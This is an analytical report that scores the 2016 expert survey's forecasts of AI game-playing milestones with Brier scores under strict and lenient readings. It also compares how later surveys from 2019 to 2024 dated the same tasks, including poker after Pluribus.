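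If "two" means at least two, and the four tasks were independent and equally likely to succeed, his guess implies a chance of about 35% for each. He had thought about it for less than 15 minutes and gave it little weight. But the guess shows that someone can accept the objection and still think each task was probably out of reach.

Grace judged the Atari milestone more leniently, asking whether DeepMind "did or could" meet each condition. She therefore considered the task probably feasible, while Levermore marked it as unmet. They disagree mainly about how much evidence to require.

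Survey designers can avoid the problem by asking when milestones will be "achieved and made public", as the survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) did. Such forecasts are easier to score, but respondents have to predict which tasks labs will care about as well as what labs can do. The survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* kept the 2016 definition, so its forecasts will be difficult to score for the same reason.

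### When a lab needs only more computing power

A task that only requires running a working method on more computers counts as feasible if one of the richest labs could finish it within a year. This supports a lenient verdict on the full set of Atari games, because a lab could train Agent57 on many games at the same time.

The one-year limit still matters because each round of learning builds on the one before, so adding machines doesn't always shorten a long training run. AlphaStar's league trained for 44 days. A lab could have run it eight times in a row within a year, making changes each time, and could have failed several times while working toward a stronger program or one that plays from video.

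Computing power helps less when a milestone limits how much the system can practice, as the Go task does. To score Go leniently, one has to assume that researchers would find a much more efficient method within the year, while for Atari one mostly has to assume that they would extend an existing method.

"Best-resourced" also has to mean the richest labs at the forecast date, not in 2016. A task too expensive for any lab in 2019 could become feasible by 2026 without any new ideas. So respondents were partly forecasting how rich AI labs would become, though the question didn't draw attention to this.

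### Two gradings of all 32 milestones

Levermore measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the milestone counts as met and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast adds 0.01 to the sum if the milestone is met and 0.81 if it isn't. A 50% forecast adds 0.25 either way, so someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

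The fixed-probability form gives only three points per milestone, and few fall at exactly 5.5 years. Levermore rounded down to the last probability reached by then, and rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. For writing simple Python programs, respondents gave a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten. He therefore used 10%, although a straight line between those points gives 24% at 5.5 years.

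He judged that ten of the 32 milestones had been met, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15, and that respondents had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. When he randomly shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first.

Levermore also concluded that AI had progressed faster than forecast in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The table sorts his verdicts by the rounded forecast.

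| Rounded forecast for 5.5 years | Game milestones met | Other milestones met |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 3 | 6 of 21 |
| 50% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 90% | 1 of 1 | – |

Linear interpolation between the survey's points, without rounding, implies that respondents expected about 3.3 of the seven game milestones by then, but labs had achieved only one. If respondents expected about nine milestones in all, they expected about six of the other 25, and Levermore counted nine of those 25 as met.

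He didn't score the games separately, but applying his method to his table gives a Brier score of 0.11 for the games and 0.24 for the other milestones. The games score better, even though respondents were too optimistic about them, because the Brier score penalises confident mistakes most and his rounded forecasts never gave an unmet game more than a 50% chance. Six of the other milestones were met despite a rounded forecast of only 10%. Those six, which include transcribing speech, writing Python and answering open-ended questions, account for 71% of the total error across all 32 milestones.

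Levermore then rescored the forecasts as if respondents had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or to arrive 1.5 times as fast. He reported worse scores for both, of 0.26 or 0.27 for the slower forecasts (his article gives both figures) and 0.29 for the faster ones. Applying his rounding rule to his published table reproduces the original 0.21 but gives only 0.24 and 0.25 for the alternatives, so the actual forecasts still score best, but by a smaller margin than he reported.

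Slower forecasts would have done better on the games alone. If respondents had expected every game to take 1.5 times as long, their score would have fallen from 0.11 to 0.04, where lower is better. With the faster forecasts, it would have risen to 0.19. By his verdicts, respondents were too optimistic about games, but the overall result doesn't show this because they were too pessimistic about language tasks.

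More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had all expected slower progress.

Alexander used a simpler test, comparing the year AI reached each milestone with the year by which respondents had given it a 50% chance. He counted six forecasts as too early and six as too late, and found no consistent bias. But the dates in his table give seven or eight that were too early, depending on whether a half-year gap counts, which is still fairly balanced.

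The game forecasts were less balanced, with none met early. Like Levermore, Alexander counted only poker as met, and he put it exactly on time. He counted StarCraft II, Atari after 20 minutes and Angry Birds as overdue, and the other three had not yet reached their 50% dates. His table lists 2020 as the forecast date for StarCraft II, although the survey's median of five years gives 2021. Both dates had passed when he wrote, so the error doesn't affect his count.

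By early 2023, only three of the 32 milestones had reached the dates by which respondents were 90% sure they would be met: Angry Birds, poker and sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes. Alexander was also impressed that respondents had missed only one of these, Angry Birds, but one miss out of three is not remarkable accuracy. If Agent57's early success counts, the forecast for that milestone was also far off, because it was much too late.

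### The games after five and a half years

The table shows scores for the fixed-probability game forecasts when only poker counts as met, first with Levermore's rounding and then with straight lines between the survey's points. These scores and the ten-year scores that follow were calculated for this report from the survey's medians; neither grader published them.

| Milestone | Rounded forecast | Squared error | Straight-line forecast | Squared error |
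|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Poker (met) | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| StarCraft II | 50% | 0.25 | 54% | 0.29 |
| Atari after 20 minutes | 50% | 0.25 | 54% | 0.29 |
| All Atari games | 10% | 0.01 | 14% | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar game after ten minutes | 10% | 0.01 | 14% | 0.02 |
| Go with limited practice | 10% | 0.01 | 26% | 0.07 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.11** | | **0.19** |

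Most of the difference comes from Angry Birds. Respondents gave it a 50% chance after four years and a 90% chance after six, so rounding 5.5 years down to the four-year forecast ignores most of the increase. Half a year later, Levermore's method would have used 90%, and the games' score would have risen from 0.11 to 0.19 without any change in what AI could do. The straight-line figure is fairer because it depends less on the exact date of scoring.

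When only one of the seven milestones counts as met, even a score of 0.11 is unimpressive. Someone who knew nothing about the differences between the games would have scored 0.12 by giving each a 10% chance.

People given the fixed-years form provided no probability for any date before ten years. One of Levermore's readers suggested estimating earlier probabilities by assuming a constant risk, so that a task has the same chance of becoming feasible in each year that it remains out of reach. If P is the probability after ten years, the probability after 5.5 years is then

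1 − (1 − P)^0.55

For Angry Birds, a 90% chance after ten years becomes 72% after 5.5 years. If only poker counts as met, this gives the fixed-years respondents a score of 0.17 for the games, slightly better than the fixed-probability respondents' straight-line score. The assumption is crude, because a task that needs several advances is probably less likely to become feasible in the first year than in the eighth.

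The 5.5-year forecasts score worse under the lenient reading. Counting all Atari games as met raises the score from 0.11 to 0.23 with rounding and from 0.19 to 0.29 with straight lines. Respondents gave that milestone only a 10–14% chance by then, so counting it as met adds a large error. Counting StarCraft II as well leaves the rounded score at 0.23, because a 50% forecast gets the same penalty whether or not the milestone is met, and lowers the straight-line score slightly, to 0.28. Levermore's change of mind about StarCraft didn't affect his overall score for the same reason.

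### The games after ten years

Respondents given the fixed-years form estimated probabilities for mid-2026 directly, so their answers need no rounding. Their median probabilities for the seven games add up to 3.55, the number of milestones they expected to be feasible by then. Respondents given the fixed-probability form were much more optimistic. Under Levermore's method, their forecasts round to 90% for Angry Birds, poker, StarCraft II and Atari after 20 minutes, and 50% for the other three, for a total of 5.1.

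| Milestones counted as met | Number | Brier score, fixed-years form | Brier score, fixed-probability form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Poker, all Atari games, StarCraft II | 3 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| The same three and Atari after 20 minutes | 4 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| The same three and Angry Birds | 4 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| All five of these | 5 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

With only poker counted as met, both groups did worse than someone who answered 50% to everything. The fixed-probability group did far worse, because it gave a 90% chance to three tasks that no public system had done. Counting poker as unmet too, because Pluribus never played a tournament, would raise the fixed-years score to 0.32.

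The best estimate on the lenient reading is the third row, with four milestones met. That is close to the 3.55 that the fixed-years respondents expected, but they misjudged Angry Birds, to which they gave the highest probability of all, and their score of 0.24 is hardly better than always answering 50%. The lenient reading helps the fixed-probability group much more, lowering its score from 0.46 to 0.23, because two of the tasks it was most confident about now count as successes.

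Angry Birds changes the fixed-years score the most. Adding it to poker, Atari and StarCraft cuts the score from 0.21 to 0.10, which would make respondents look like excellent forecasters. The case for adding it depends on the disputed reading that lets a program test its shots in an exact copy of the game.

Like the survey's respondents, Metaculus forecasters expected too much of Angry Birds programs. The 70 who answered *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016) put the chance of a win at 60%, but the programs lost, giving the forecast a squared error of 0.36. In one respect these forecasters were more optimistic than the survey's respondents, because the median respondent given the fixed-probability form did not expect a 10% chance until mid-2018. But the survey's task, beating the best players, was harder.

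The unfamiliar-game milestone could still change the ten-year scores. If a lab demonstrates novice-level play on randomly chosen games before mid-2027, the task will count as feasible in mid-2026. Adding it to the four lenient successes would raise the fixed-years score from 0.24 to 0.31, because the fixed-years group gave it only a 25% chance. The fixed-probability score wouldn't change, because the fixed-probability group gave it 50%.

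### Why seven forecasts can't establish calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts at each probability, but in the fixed-years form, only two of the seven game milestones, poker and StarCraft II, had the same probability (70%).

If the fixed-years probabilities for the games were exactly right, the expected Brier score would be the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.18 rather than zero, because events with a 70% chance sometimes fail to happen. If the outcomes were also independent, the score's standard deviation would be about 0.07. The strict score of 0.27 and the most favourable score of 0.10 are both slightly more than one standard deviation from 0.18, so neither is good evidence for or against calibration.

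Counting the successes is a sharper test of whether respondents were too optimistic overall. If the outcomes were independent and the probabilities correct, the chance of one success or none would be only 3%. The strict reading therefore gives some reason to think the fixed-years forecasts were too optimistic, but four successes would be quite ordinary under the same assumptions.

The fixed-probability forecasts fail more clearly on the strict reading. Their expected score is 0.16, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the actual score of 0.46. Either those respondents were overconfident, or public achievement is a poor measure of what they were asked to predict. On the best lenient estimate, their score is only about one standard deviation worse than expected.

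The seven outcomes are related, so they contain less information than the seven independent outcomes assumed in these calculations. Two milestones involve Atari games, and DeepMind produced the main evidence on several others. When a leading lab loses interest in games, anyone is less likely to meet the remaining milestones. The scorer's choices also link the outcomes, because someone willing to infer what a lab could have done for Atari will probably do the same for StarCraft.

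The scores also describe the median forecast, not the typical researcher's. Grace and colleagues noted that combined predictions can be much more accurate than those of a randomly chosen person. For example, if half of a group gives an event a 10% chance and the other half gives it 90%, the average forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25, while the individuals' squared errors average 0.41. A good score for the median would therefore not show that most respondents could forecast game-playing AI well. Each median also came from so few people that a few different answers could have changed the scores noticeably.

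### Dates and verdicts

The lenient column gives the most likely verdict on present evidence, with the main condition where one matters.

| Milestone | 50% date, fixed-probability form | Aggregate median date | Strict verdict | Lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | mid-2020 | mid-2019 | Not met | Disputed: feasible by about 2020 with an exact copy of the game, but not shown under contest conditions |
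| Poker | mid-2019 | early 2020 | Met in July 2019, unless the wording requires tournament play | Met, probably feasible from about mid-2018 |
| StarCraft II | mid-2021 | mid-2022 | Not met | Probably met in 2019 |
| Atari after 20 minutes | mid-2021 | early 2023 | Not met | Slightly more likely than not met, around 2024 |
| All Atari games | mid-2026 | spring 2025 | Not met | Probably met by March 2020 |
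| Unfamiliar game after ten minutes | mid-2026 | late 2028 | Not met | Close, but not yet shown for real-time games |
| Go with limited practice | start of 2025 | early 2034 | Not met | Probably not met |

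## How later surveys dated the same game tasks

The poker forecast is the clearest success of the seven. Yet in 2022, three years after Pluribus beat its professional opponents, researchers asked the same question expected AI to need another five years. Later surveys therefore help show whether the 2016 respondents knew something about game-playing AI or were lucky.

### Four more surveys

*Forecasting AI Progress* describes the first follow-up, which ran mainly in September and October 2019. The survey drew forecasts from 296 new respondents and 49 people whose answers the team could match to their own from 2016. Asking the same people again is the best way to tell a change of opinion from a change of respondents. But each person had dated only four of the 32 tasks in 2016, so the 49 provide at most about six repeat answers per task.

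The 2019 dates are also hard to compare with the earlier ones. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the 2019 team reworded or altered many questions. For example, the team asked when a task would be publicly achieved instead of when it would be feasible, so a later date might only mean that a respondent expected labs to ignore the task.

The 2019 team also combined answers differently. As before, it fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but it then took the median of each of the curve's two parameters across respondents instead of averaging the curves. Applied to the 2016 answers about human-level AI, this method gives a 50% chance by 2058, compared with 2061 under the original method. The team found that several milestones had moved closer since 2016, but the examples it highlights are writing a bestselling novel, assembling LEGO and composing a hit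 song, none of which are game tasks.

AI Impacts then repeated the original survey twice, almost unchanged. It received 738 responses between June and August 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. The 2023 survey had 39 tasks, including all 32 from 2016. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the organisers kept the old tasks whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them. Each task received about 250 answers, compared with 24 to 44 for the games in 2016.

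A fourth follow-up took place in December 2024. AI Impacts announced the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, says they came out in September 2026. Both the announcement and Portfolio's article focus on broader questions than games, such as when machines will outperform people at every task.

### How far the dates moved

The table covers only the fixed-probability form. The 2022 dates come from Alexander, because AI Impacts' summary of that survey has no dates for individual tasks. His dates for the 2016 survey match its medians for every game except StarCraft II, which the table corrects. The last column shows how the average answer changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The organisers excluded the most extreme answers from these averages.

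| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 survey (years away) | 50% date in 2022 survey (years away) | Date moved later by | Average answer in 2023, compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | mid-2019 (3) | mid-2027 (5) | 8 years | 1.0 years shorter |
| Go with limited practice | start of 2025 (8.5) | mid-2032 (10) | 7.5 years | 1.6 years shorter |
| Atari after 20 minutes | mid-2021 (5) | mid-2027 (5) | 6 years | 1.6 years shorter |
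| Unfamiliar game after ten minutes | mid-2026 (10) | mid-2032 (10) | 6 years | 2.4 years shorter |
| Angry Birds | mid-2020 (4) | mid-2024 (2) | 4 years | 0.2 years shorter |
| StarCraft II | mid-2021 (5) | mid-2025 (3) | 4 years | 0.5 years longer |
| All Atari games | mid-2026 (10) | mid-2027 (5) | 1 year | 0.4 years longer |

In the six years between the surveys, the game dates moved an average of 5.2 years later, or 5.4 years using Alexander's date for StarCraft. Alexander found a median shift of three years across all 32 milestones. The games account for much of that shift, since their median was six years, compared with two for the other 25 milestones.

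The dates the 2022 survey gave for Angry Birds and StarCraft II have passed, and nobody has publicly met either milestone. Respondents had again expected Angry Birds before any other task. Across all the tasks, Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order respondents predicted in 2022 and the order in which AI achieved the tasks.

These dates should not be mixed with aggregate medians. Lubin's *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything* reported the 2016 aggregate medians as three years for Angry Birds, four for poker and six for StarCraft. Comparing those medians with Alexander's 2022 dates would give shifts of five, seven and three years, instead of the four, eight and four in the table.

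In the fixed-probability form, the forecast date for Go moved 7.5 years later between 2016 and 2022, but the aggregate median moved slightly earlier. It was 17.6 years away in 2016, which put it in early 2034, and no more than ten years away in 2023, which put it in 2033 at the latest. The ten-year limit follows from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which lists six tasks as more than ten years away, none of them a game.

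### Had respondents heard of Pluribus?

The simplest explanation for the 2022 poker forecast is that most respondents didn't know about Pluribus. The survey still assigned tasks at random, and the poker question didn't mention recent programs.

The notes on other games were no more helpful. In 2023, the Atari questions still referred to DQN and the Go question to the original AlphaGo. The StarCraft question listed what makes the game difficult but didn't mention AlphaStar. The organisers estimated that the whole questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes, so few people can have looked up the latest results.

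If ignorance alone explained the poker answers, respondents who knew about Pluribus should have answered zero years and everyone else several years. Alexander says a few respondents did answer zero. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so researchers could check how many did and whether the remaining answers look like those for unsolved tasks.

Not knowing about a 2019 result can't have affected a forecast made in 2016. But if most researchers hadn't noticed that AI could beat poker professionals, they probably weren't following poker research closely. That makes it harder to attribute the accuracy of the 2016 forecast to expertise. The evidence is indirect, because only 45 of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016.

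### Did they have a real tournament in mind?

Respondents may instead have known about Pluribus but thought it fell short because it played only cash games. Someone who read the wording literally could reasonably have said in 2022 that no program had shown it could win such a tournament.

However, that doesn't easily justify a five-year wait. Someone who knew how cheaply Brown and Sandholm had built Pluribus would need a reason to think a rich lab couldn't adapt it to tournaments within a year.

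Alexander also considers grouping unfamiliar images and writing simple Python algorithms already achieved in 2021, but respondents in 2022 expected both in 2025. Strict readings of the questions could explain some of this gap as well. In the Python question, for example, the system receives only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, while a language model has usually seen many sorting programs in training.

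If respondents had a real tournament in mind, the 2016 poker forecast looks worse. People who read the question the same way in 2016 were predicting tournament-level play by mid-2019, which nobody demonstrated. The survey would then have no clear success among its game forecasts.

### Customary waiting times

Alexander proposes that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the current year. He compares this to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. In both 2016 and 2022, he says, respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, moderately hard ones five to ten, and very hard ones about 50.

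On this view, people say "six years" to mean that a problem is hard but researchers are making progress. That answer implies 2022 if given in 2016, and 2028 if given in 2022. If AI succeeds in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, even though both people gave the same answer.

Alexander considered whether the poker question was confusing, since respondents might not expect a survey about the future to include something AI could already do. To check, he looked at five tasks that his judges thought ChatGPT could do when it came out, about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years, about as long as other hard-sounding tasks. The right answer was zero, because a task that a lab completes within a year already counts as feasible.

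This comparison makes it less likely that confusion about already-solved tasks explains the poker answer. It can't distinguish answers given out of habit from answers given out of ignorance, because respondents outside OpenAI had little way of knowing what the company was about to release.

Many of the forecasts are round numbers. In Alexander's table for 2022, 16 of the 32 tasks were forecast to be exactly five years away and another six exactly ten. But people who have thought carefully also give round numbers when they are unsure. And the forecasts for eight tasks, including all Atari games, fell from exactly ten years in 2016 to exactly five in 2022, which wouldn't have happened if respondents always gave the same number for the same task.

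A date that keeps moving later isn't necessarily a sign of careless forecasting either. Under the constant-risk assumption, with a chance h of success each year, the wait for a 50% chance is the value of t for which

1 − (1 − h)ᵗ = 50%

If AI has a 13% chance of achieving a task each year, it has a 50% chance of doing so within about five years. If the task is still out of reach six years later and the forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance hasn't changed, the answer is again five years. A forecaster could therefore reasonably move the date for the 20-minute Atari task from 2021 to 2027. This doesn't justify the poker answer, because a leading lab could probably have met that milestone well before 2022.

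The predicted wait stayed the same for two of the seven games, Atari after 20 minutes and the unfamiliar game. It got shorter for Angry Birds, StarCraft II and all Atari games, and longer for poker and Go. So few people answered each form in 2016 that the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the wait for all Atari games halved, which suggests that some respondents had noticed progress such as Agent57.

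If habit produced the 2016 answers, the poker forecast came true mostly by luck. Respondents had put four games between three and five years away, and on a strict reading AI met only the poker forecast on time. Habit would also explain the early date for Angry Birds, which sounds easy. On a lenient reading the short forecasts look better, because those for StarCraft II and Atari after 20 minutes probably count as met too.

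### What changed in 2023 and 2024

By October 2023, Pluribus was more than four years old, but respondents still didn't treat poker as solved. Their average answer was one year shorter than in 2022, with a confidence interval from 1.4 years longer to 3.5 years shorter. Answers had typically been about five years, and they would have dropped close to zero if most respondents had realised that AI could already do the task.

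The average forecast wait did not change by a statistically significant amount between those surveys for any of the seven games. It did for seven of the other 25 tasks, becoming shorter each time, and five of those seven involve language or speech. The wait for AI to write a bestseller fell by 6.1 years, and the wait for good answers to questions without a settled answer fell by 5.0 years. The contrast with games could be chance, since seven changes spread at random among the 32 tasks would miss every game about 14% of the time. But it is what one would expect if respondents had noticed ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out between the two surveys, and had heard little new about games.

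The 2023 answers therefore count against the strongest version of Alexander's argument, that people give the same waiting time regardless of events. They fit well with a weaker version, that researchers revise their forecasts after widely publicised advances and otherwise fall back on familiar numbers. The poker forecast may also have stayed the same because respondents read the question strictly, and no well-known program had entered a tournament in the meantime.

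The 2024 survey's main result is a poor guide to what respondents think about poker. According to Portfolio, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 in the previous survey. But that date had already moved up by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the poker answers barely changed.

Ignorance and habit together probably explain most of the poker answer, because someone who doesn't know the state of poker research still has to write down a number. The organisers could test this by telling half of the respondents about Pluribus before they answer. If that half answered zero and the other half didn't, the other half probably hadn't known about it. If the informed half still wrote "five years", the organisers could ask them what they thought a program still had to achieve.
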